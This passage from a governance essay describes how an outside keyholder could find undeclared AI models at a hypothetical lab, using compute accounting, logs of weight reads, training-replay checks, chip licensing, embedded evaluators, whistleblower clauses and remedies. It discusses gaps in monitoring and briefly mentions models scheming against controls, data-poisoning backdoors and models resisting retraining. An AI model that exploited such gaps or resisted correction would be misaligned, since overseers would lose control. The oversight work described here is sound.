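| Reinforcement learning with 100 times the ministry job's computing | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 2,500 | 0.0035% |
| The ministry assistant | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 25 | 0.000035% |

The accounts would have to be accurate to one part in 2.9 million to reveal the ministry assistant. A 2% gap could hide 57,600 jobs of that size. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Calder's 2% gap is already near the bottom of that range.

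Better compute meters wouldn't change this much. Compute accounting can protect a keyholder against a large model trained in secret, but to catch models secretly derived from existing ones, the keyholder has to watch who reads the weights and which models start being used for real work.

### Logs of who reads the weights

A program has to read the parent's weights before it can fine-tune a model, so the keyholder can check that read against the register, however little computing follows. If Calder does 2,000 registered fine-tuning runs in a month and its training jobs read the weights 2,001 times, the keyholder can ask about the extra read. Chip-hours can't be compared this exactly, because each figure is an estimate.

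To prepare for the log, Calder has to encrypt every stored copy of the weights, including the intermediate versions saved during training. Each time a separate service releases the decryption key, it records which program requested the key, on which machine, and for which registered job. These entries should go in an append-only log, and outsiders should keep hashes of it. The keyholder also needs an inventory of existing copies on the first day, because the log won't show copies made earlier.

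Some of these controls are ordinary security practice. METR's template *Safety Security Framework* includes encrypting unreleased weights and limiting unmonitored access to them inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne call for strong access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats, but describe all of these as significantly underdeveloped. A chief executive could also order the security team to release a key without recording it, so the company should not have sole control of the service that releases keys or of its log. Routine reads can go through automatically, but copying the weights to a new location should need the keyholder's signature.

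Baker and colleagues suggest that security features built into chips could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only other chips with the same features could read them. Of their six approaches, they think only this one and network taps, which are devices that inspect the data passing between chips, might verify even small uses of a model. Neither is ready to use in this way.

A weight log shows that a registered job read the weights, but not everything the job did with them, so the keyholder still has to check what the job produced. The log also misses distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Distillation usually takes a great many answers, though, so the keyholder can look in the request lists for accounts that collect them in bulk.

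### A register that works in both directions

The register of derivatives lists each model's parents, but it is more useful for finding undeclared models if it also lists what each model has helped to make. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's September guidelines recommend something similar so that engineers can undo the effects of a misaligned model. The guidelines call for training systems that make it easy to find every later use of such a model, such as generating data or grading other models' answers.

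Suppose the training records for Calder's next flagship model show that a model called K graded 300,000 answers, but K is not in the register. The keyholder has then found an undeclared model without searching any data centres. To hide K, Calder would also have to falsify the flagship's records, which the keyholder might detect by re-running parts of the training.

The keyholder can also have software scan storage for full copies of Calder's weights. Each copy takes up 1.2 terabytes, so the software can look for files of that size and check them against the register. Add-on weights are much smaller and easier to overlook, but they do nothing without the full weights.

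### Catching a derivative when it starts work

A hidden model has little effect until someone connects it to people or data. Calder's February model needed access to applicants' files, security alerts and the company's source code. Each of these is kept in a system with its own access list, and Calder could configure those systems to accept only models with the keyholder's signed approval. If an undeclared model tried to open the applicants' files, it would fail, and the system would record the attempt.

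With this approach, the keyholder also has far fewer places to watch. Calder may do thousands of fine-tuning runs, but it might have only a dozen systems that hold sensitive data or can change something important. The keyholder should review the access lists for those systems every month and ask about any account that belongs to a program rather than a person.

It doesn't cover a model that the chief executive only consults in a chat window, since a model can give advice without being connected to anything else. To find such a model, the keyholder has to rely on the weight log and on tips from staff.

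### Checking that a declared run produced the declared model

Calder might register a fine-tuning run on nursing questions and then submit a model that it had also trained on something else. To rule this out, the keyholder needs evidence that the registered data and code produced the submitted weights.

In 2021, researchers proposed proof-of-learning, which checks a training run by repeating parts of it. The system that Jin and colleagues built for cloud fine-tuning also works this way. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version for scientific research. The checker repeats randomly chosen segments of a run and measures how far each result is from the one the researcher recorded, relative to how much the model changed during the segment.

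Even an honest rerun of the same computation gives slightly different results on different kinds of chip. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a check that reruns the computation and allows for these differences. It also notes that cryptographic proofs of training still require a lot of computation.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reduces the computation needed for replay by recording a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step. The system signs each record, adds it to an append-only chain and repeats about 1% of the steps. The fingerprints tie the end of each step to the start of the next, so any extra training a developer added between steps would leave a mismatch. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system almost always detected tainted data in the amounts that had been effective in earlier experiments. Banerjee and Aarne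 cite one such experiment, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights.

For the model with about 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to memory use. Calder's model has 600 billion active weights, 300 times as many, and nobody knows whether these percentages would hold at that size. If they did, a month-long run could take almost six days longer, a serious delay for a company racing its competitors. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that signs the records on the developer's machines, and it assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, where researchers certify their own work. It is much less safe when the developer has AI models that are very good at finding software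 flaws, so a keyholder should want the signing program in attested hardware.

Small jobs are easier to check because the keyholder could repeat them in full instead of sampling. Repeating the ministry fine-tune would take 25 chip-hours. If Calder promotes 30 derivatives of that size in a month, repeating all of them would take 750 chip-hours, compared with 240,000 for repeating 1% of the flagship run.

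None of these methods can reveal a second model that Calder trained somewhere else. But the keyholder can refuse to approve any model without a training record, and then Calder can't use a model from an undeclared run for declared work.

### Chips that need outside permission

A keyholder could try to prevent undeclared runs, rather than detect them afterwards, by requiring a signature before a large job starts. The simplest way is to change the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, to reject any job above a set size that the keyholder hasn't signed for. Calder could build this now, but its own administrators would run the scheduler and could remove the check if leadership ordered them to.

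Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report on the safety case for a training run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. The guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check the documents' claims. The veto holders are all employees whom a chief executive could replace, but adding an outside signature to such a process would be a small change.

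Hardware could make the rule harder to remove. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and control which other chips it could work with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that such devices could issue a receipt for every job. A developer could prove that it had trained nothing above a given size by showing that its receipts added up to its full capacity. These are still proposals, and in July 2025 Baker and colleagues listed designing and making suitable network taps among the unsolved problems.

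The size limit determines how many signatures the keyholder has to give. If Calder needs one for any job over 240,000 chip-hours (10,000 chips for a day), it has enough chips to run at most 300 such jobs a month. A limit of 25 chip-hours could produce up to 2.9 million requests a month. Licensing, like compute accounting, therefore works only for large runs. The limit should also apply to the total training done on one set of weights, since Calder could otherwise split a large run into smaller ones.

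Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, which would be a cheaper restriction. A group of 128 chips could still answer questions for customers, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. However, a single group would still finish the ministry fine-tune in about 12 minutes.

A body that can block a company's chips could abuse that power, or a government could force it to. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. The officers who share the keyholder's signing key should therefore not all answer to the same institution. The licence should also apply only to training, so a dispute can't cut off Calder's customers.

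### Computing rented elsewhere

Calder could also train a model on another company's chips. The agreement should cover every chip Calder uses, including those its affiliates and contractors rent for it, and should require cloud providers to confirm usage directly to the keyholder. An auditor who reads the company's payments can find large rentals that Calder did not declare. For example, 1.44 million chip-hours would cost $3.6 million at an invented but plausible price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The ministry fine-tune would cost $62.50, which someone could pay with a personal credit card, so it might not appear in the company's payments.

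However, fine-tuning an approved model on rented chips requires copying its weights out of Calder's storage. The log would record the copy, and the inheritance rule already requires approval before weights leave the company's control.

That doesn't help if Calder starts from a model that another company offers as a free download. The training could run entirely on rented machines, without using Calder's weights or chips. The result would probably be weaker than Calder's best model, but it might be good enough to screen job applicants or draft lobbying letters. The rule that no model may do work without approval would still apply to it, so the keyholder's best chance of finding it is when it connects to Calder's systems.

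A data centre that Calder had concealed completely would be harder still to find. Baker and colleagues turn to national intelligence agencies for this, supplemented by satellite images. A private keyholder has neither the staff nor the legal power to do such work, but it can ask Calder to let chip suppliers disclose their sales to the lab. Governments could help by requiring suppliers to report large sales.

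A clause on completeness could read:

> The company will list every chip it owns, rents or uses through anyone else, and every stored copy of a covered model's weights. Each month it will match its chip-hours to registered jobs, and the keyholder may investigate any gap above 1%. A service outside the company's sole control will log every read of the weights. Any job, copy or read without a matching entry is a breach, however small, unless the company reports it before the keyholder finds it.

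The last sentence gives Calder's staff a reason to admit honest mistakes, which will be common because engineers forget to register experiments and failed jobs restart under new names.

### Secrecy and security

A company's list of jobs and chip-hours shows how it divides its computing among projects, which would be valuable to competitors. To protect this information, Baker and colleagues suggest copying nuclear inspectors, who read equipment logs inside the plant while its owner supervises. Calder could also open a random sample of the keyholder's meters to check that they record nothing else. The keyholder would take away only totals, hashes and unexplained gaps. The records in Liu and Sharma's system are also meant to keep the training method private. A checker with only these records and the final model can look for undeclared data, but also needs the training data to catch a developer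 that falsely claims to have left something out.

Companies can also object that new devices and records help thieves. This is partly right, since a spy could use a list of where every copy of the weights is stored. The full list should stay on Calder's premises, where the keyholder's inspectors can read it. Calder also has its own reasons to want the log, because an unmatched read could reveal a theft as well as an order from leadership.

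The hardest claim to deal with is that a project is too sensitive for even its existence to be known. Leadership could say this about any model it wanted to hide, so the agreement shouldn't make an exception for such projects. Calder could instead make a sealed entry in the register, containing a hash of the weights, the chip-hours, the date, the number of users and the name of a keyholder officer with the right clearance. Only that officer would see what the model was for. The other officers would know that it existed, and could ask why a project with 40,000 chip-hours had only three users.

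Governments could make these terms easier to accept. Stix and colleagues suggest giving companies access to energy or stronger security in return for information about their internal systems. So far, officials have been cautious about requiring anything. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that AI progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing the most advanced systems, and that risks were now appearing during development. It plans to work with the companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements. For now, a keyholder that wants a complete list of models will have to negotiate for the inspections, logs and access rights itself.

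## Inspectors, whistleblowers and penalties

Calder's own staff and software would write most of the records its keyholder relies on. If an engineer enters a training job in the register as an "evaluation", a hash can't show whether the engineer was being honest. To find out, the keyholder needs people who can ask questions inside the company, read its working documents and hear from staff who were there.

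METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has shown what outside reviewers can find. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic, in summarising a staff survey, had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and thought Anthropic's report did not establish this.

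The next disagreement concerned what Anthropic left out of its public report. In August the company announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a keyholder who read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold of two than it was.

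### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools.

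Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact the evidence for them. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows METR's conclusions and which evidence is missing, but can't check the reasoning.

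METR's role is to assess and publish, and none of the published terms allows it to halt a training run or a release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is no real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The ties haven't stopped METR from contradicting Anthropic in print, so this complaint seems weaker than the other, which is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but banks cannot revoke their supervisors' authority.

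### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November fall well short of it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

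Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models.

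Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let Apollo see selected models and saved versions from training, along with training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

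METR is starting its work at OpenAI by studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can question saved versions of the model and read monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

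None of the four has an announced power to stop anything. However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, and may take disputes over access directly to the committee. Every embedded assessor should have the same rights, so that a finding about an internal model can reach someone able to act on it even if the public never reads it.

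The announced scopes give a rough idea of which of the four routes each assessor might notice:

| Assessor | Could notice | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal models in use without approval, and gradual changes if it stays long enough | A derivative or system prompt that it had no reason to open |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Odd behaviour in internal models, and differences between the versions it compares | Edits to the prompts of public products |
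| METR at OpenAI | Changes during the largest training run | Small fine-tuned derivatives made afterwards |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unexpected changes inside a model as it trains | Anything done without training |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Weak tests that would let a harmful "minor" update pass | Derivatives outside its handful of models |

An assessor with the right access may still not be testing for what the keyholder wants to know. Apollo, for example, will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. If Calder's leadership trained a model to put the chief executive first, the model would be doing what its developer intended, so it could pass Apollo's tests.

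Short inspections can also miss gradual changes. Calder's refusal rate fell over eleven months, and a six-week visit would have covered one or two of the updates. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with the same access as staff who do similar work and terms agreed in advance. OpenAI's arrangements are pilots, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but if assessors find that leadership bypassed an approval, they should tell the keyholder the same day.

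### The White House Accord

The US government has also asked AI companies to hire outside auditors, though it can't compel them to. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

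By 31 December 2026 each should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. The White House's wording commits companies to hiring an auditor but does not specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone must act on the findings. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the accord with a six-week pilot. A keyholder could still use the board committee's January meeting to ask whether the new standards cover internal models and changes to system prompts.

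### Staff who speak up

The engineer who installed Calder's August edit is the most likely person to notice it. Whether that engineer can safely tell anyone depends on the law and the approval agreement.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. The company need not brief an officer or director whom the report accuses.

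New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to a supervisor or a public body. The amendments signed in March 2026 added no whistleblower protections, and they cut the Act's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

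The incident rules in both states are poorly suited to a keyholder's concerns. California counts unauthorised tampering with model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and tampering ordered by a chief executive would usually be authorised. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but Calder's February model did not deceive the company's leaders.

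Neither state's protections cover a report to a private keyholder, or a recruiter who notices that a screening tool has become unfair. The agreement has to supply both:

> The company will not punish any employee, contractor or former employee for telling the keyholder something they reasonably believe shows a breach of this agreement. No confidentiality duty prevents such a report. The keyholder will not reveal the person's name to the company without that person's consent. Anyone the company punishes for such a report may enforce this clause in court.

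The last sentence matters because courts don't always let people enforce a contract they didn't sign. The company also has to show the clause to its staff, ideally when they join and again each year. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the keyholder should treat each one as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

### Models that refuse or report

As AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people will be there to notice misconduct. Forethought proposes giving these systems limits, so that they refuse to help with a seizure of power or to build hidden loyalties into other models.

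Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares Claude to the "many hands" that such projects have traditionally needed. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power is accountable, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining.

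The constitution is more cautious about reporting. It accepts in principle that a model might report severe wrongdoing to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, it asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorised reporting, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from models.

The likely number of false reports supports this caution. If Calder's models handle 10 million requests a day and wrongly suspect misconduct in one request out of 100,000, they would send 100 false reports a day, and people would soon stop reading them. But a company and its keyholder can authorise reports about a narrower set of events. Suppose Calder's coding assistant has to check for a signed approval whenever someone asks it to promote a model, change a live system prompt or alter the software that checks signatures.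 If the approval is missing, it declines and notifies the keyholder. With 500 such requests a day and the same error rate, it would send about two false reports a year. The assistant doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, and the reports are not unauthorised whistleblowing because the company agreed to them in advance.

Leadership can retrain the assistant or use one without the rule. Training a model to resist retraining would be a bad solution, because the company has to be able to correct a faulty model, and a keyholder should refuse to approve one that resists. The protection has to come from outside the model. Removing the rule changes an approved configuration, so it needs the keyholder's consent, and if leadership goes ahead without that consent, the hashes won't match. A model that refuses mostly adds delay and a record, because a human engineer or a helpful-only model could still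 do the work.

### Remedies, from mild to severe

An inspector's finding has little effect if the only possible response is to cancel the whole agreement, because a keyholder will hesitate to do that over one unregistered model. The agreement should set out smaller steps in advance:

| Remedy | When it applies | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval lapses | A configuration differs from its record, or the company blocks an inspection for 48 hours | The servers, once the keyholder withdraws its signature |
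| Published notice | The keyholder confirms a breach | The keyholder |
| Contract payment | The company used an unapproved configuration for real work | An arbitrator or court |
| Personal consequences | Someone ordered a breach or signed a false statement | A trustee holding deferred pay, the board, or prosecutors |
| Loss of computing | The company continues after the other remedies | Cloud providers, for training only |

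Automatic lapse is the most useful of these because the keyholder doesn't have to prove intent or wait for a court. The servers would check a list of withdrawn signatures at least daily and return to the last configuration that is still approved. The 48-hour rule also means that Calder gains nothing by delaying an inspector. Lapse should affect only the configuration involved in the breach, since switching off a hospital's assistant over a breach in the recruitment department would harm people who had no part in it.

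A notice does some damage to the company's reputation and warns customers, staff and officials. The keyholder should give the company a few days to reply and then publish both accounts. The keyholder must have the right to publish without the company's consent, redacting only trade secrets and security details.

A payment deters a company that calculates only if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of detection:

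> payment > gain ÷ chance of detection

If using a model two weeks early is worth $30 million to Calder and the keyholder would catch this 60% of the time, the payment has to exceed $50 million to deter it. At the same detection rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter only gains below $600,000. American courts often refuse to enforce contract payments set to punish a breach rather than to estimate its cost, so the drafter should tie the amount to something measurable, such as the company's gain and the cost of extra inspection. The money should go to an independent fund, because a keyholder that profits from breaches has a reason to find them.

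Shareholders bear most of a company's penalty, so it may not trouble the chief executive much. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. A private agreement can't create a crime, but it can require the chief executive to sign a monthly statement that no unapproved model is doing real work. A chief executive who knowingly signs a false statement would forfeit pay held by an outside trustee. The agreement must also prevent the company from reimbursing the loss.

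Cutting off computing is the last step. The cloud provider would have to agree to it in its own contract with Calder. A cutoff would not affect data centres that Calder owns unless hardware licensing becomes available. It could destroy a company over a dispute that a court later decides in the company's favour, so an arbitrator should review it within a week.

### One case from doubt to remedy

The following March, a recruiter tells the keyholder's inspector over lunch that Calder's screening tool has become stricter. The register shows no change to the approved screening configuration. That afternoon the inspector reads the access list for applicants' files and finds a nine-day-old program account that a vice-president had exempted from the signature check. The weight log links the account to a 25-chip-hour fine-tune, which Calder registered as a research study of hiring bias.

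On Tuesday the manager in charge says that the model is an experiment and that nobody relies on it. This could be true, but the inspector asks for the applicant system's records. They show that the model scored 1,140 people and that 800 of them received rejection letters within a day. The research exemption covers a model only while staff use its output to study the model, so this use is already a breach, whatever the model was for. The keyholder tells Calder to preserve the weights, the training data and the relevant messages. The vice-president's exemption lapses that evening.

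By Thursday the keyholder has run 200 of the applications through the approved model, which passes 61. The unapproved model passes only 38 of those 61. Of the 23 people it rejects, 19 had publicly criticised Calder. The 61 included 20 such critics, so about seven or eight would have been rejected if criticism made no difference. The training data contains several hundred past hiring decisions by the vice-president's team, which may explain the pattern even if nobody planned to punish critics.

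The keyholder doesn't need to settle that question to act. It suspends the research exemption for the vice-president's department and requires a fresh assessment of everyone the model scored. Calder has five days to respond before the notice appears. It pays for the reassessment and for six months of extra inspection. The messages show that the vice-president knew staff were using the scores, so the trustee withholds the vice-president's deferred pay. They don't show that the chief executive knew, and the keyholder has no ground for going further. Because Calder has cooperated, the keyholder doesn't consider action on its computing.

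The recruiter's remark started the case, but SB 53 would not have protected the recruiter for making it. If Calder had refused on Tuesday to hand over the records, the approval for the whole screening configuration would have lapsed on Thursday, and people would have had to read the applications.

### Leaders who can remove the checks

All of these arrangements depend on leaders who agreed to them but might later want to end them. A chief executive can decline to renew the inspectors' contract, appoint a friendlier board or move work to a company that the agreement doesn't cover. If leaders can do this whenever the checks would stop them from doing what they want, the checks restrain only leaders who would have acted responsibly without them.

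One of Forethought's replies is that many people who abuse power are opportunists, who act when they find that they can. This is plausible, and it is a reason to put the checks in place early, before anyone has a particular use for the power they limit. But the argument fails for someone who already has a plan, and it is weaker for a leader who loosens one rule at a time for commercial reasons and becomes an opportunist afterwards.

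Forethought also argues that removing a check is visible and harms the company that does it. Events in the autumn of 2026 support only part of this. Altman promised employee-level access in September, and OpenAI delivered much less in November. NPR and Mowshowitz both noticed within two weeks, and former OpenAI safety researchers objected to the terms, but OpenAI went ahead with the pilots. Removing an existing check, which OpenAI hadn't done, might have caused more of an outcry. Still, the episode suggests that publicity alone may do a company little harm. A check can also end without anyone removing it, as a six-week pilot does.

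Employees, directors, investors, courts and governments can also resist a leadership that tries to bypass outside approval, but their power varies a great deal. Employees lose leverage as models do more of the work. Investors may favor the bypass, and a government might be the customer that asked for it. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, unless the chief executive controls their appointment.

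The agreement can make these replies stronger by fixing what happens when someone tries to leave it:

> The company may end this agreement, or an inspector's access, only after twelve months' notice, which the keyholder will publish the same day. All duties continue during the notice period. Any amendment needs the keyholder's consent. A change of owner, corporate form or model name does not end the agreement.

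A year's notice prevents a leader from exploiting a brief opportunity, and gives staff, customers and officials time to respond while the inspectors are still on site. A state attorney general could have the right to enforce the clause under a settlement like those Delaware and California reached with OpenAI, so that Calder couldn't avoid enforcement by paying off the keyholder. A leader can still break the contract openly if the government won't enforce it. The keyholder can then only publish what it knows and ask the cloud providers to act.
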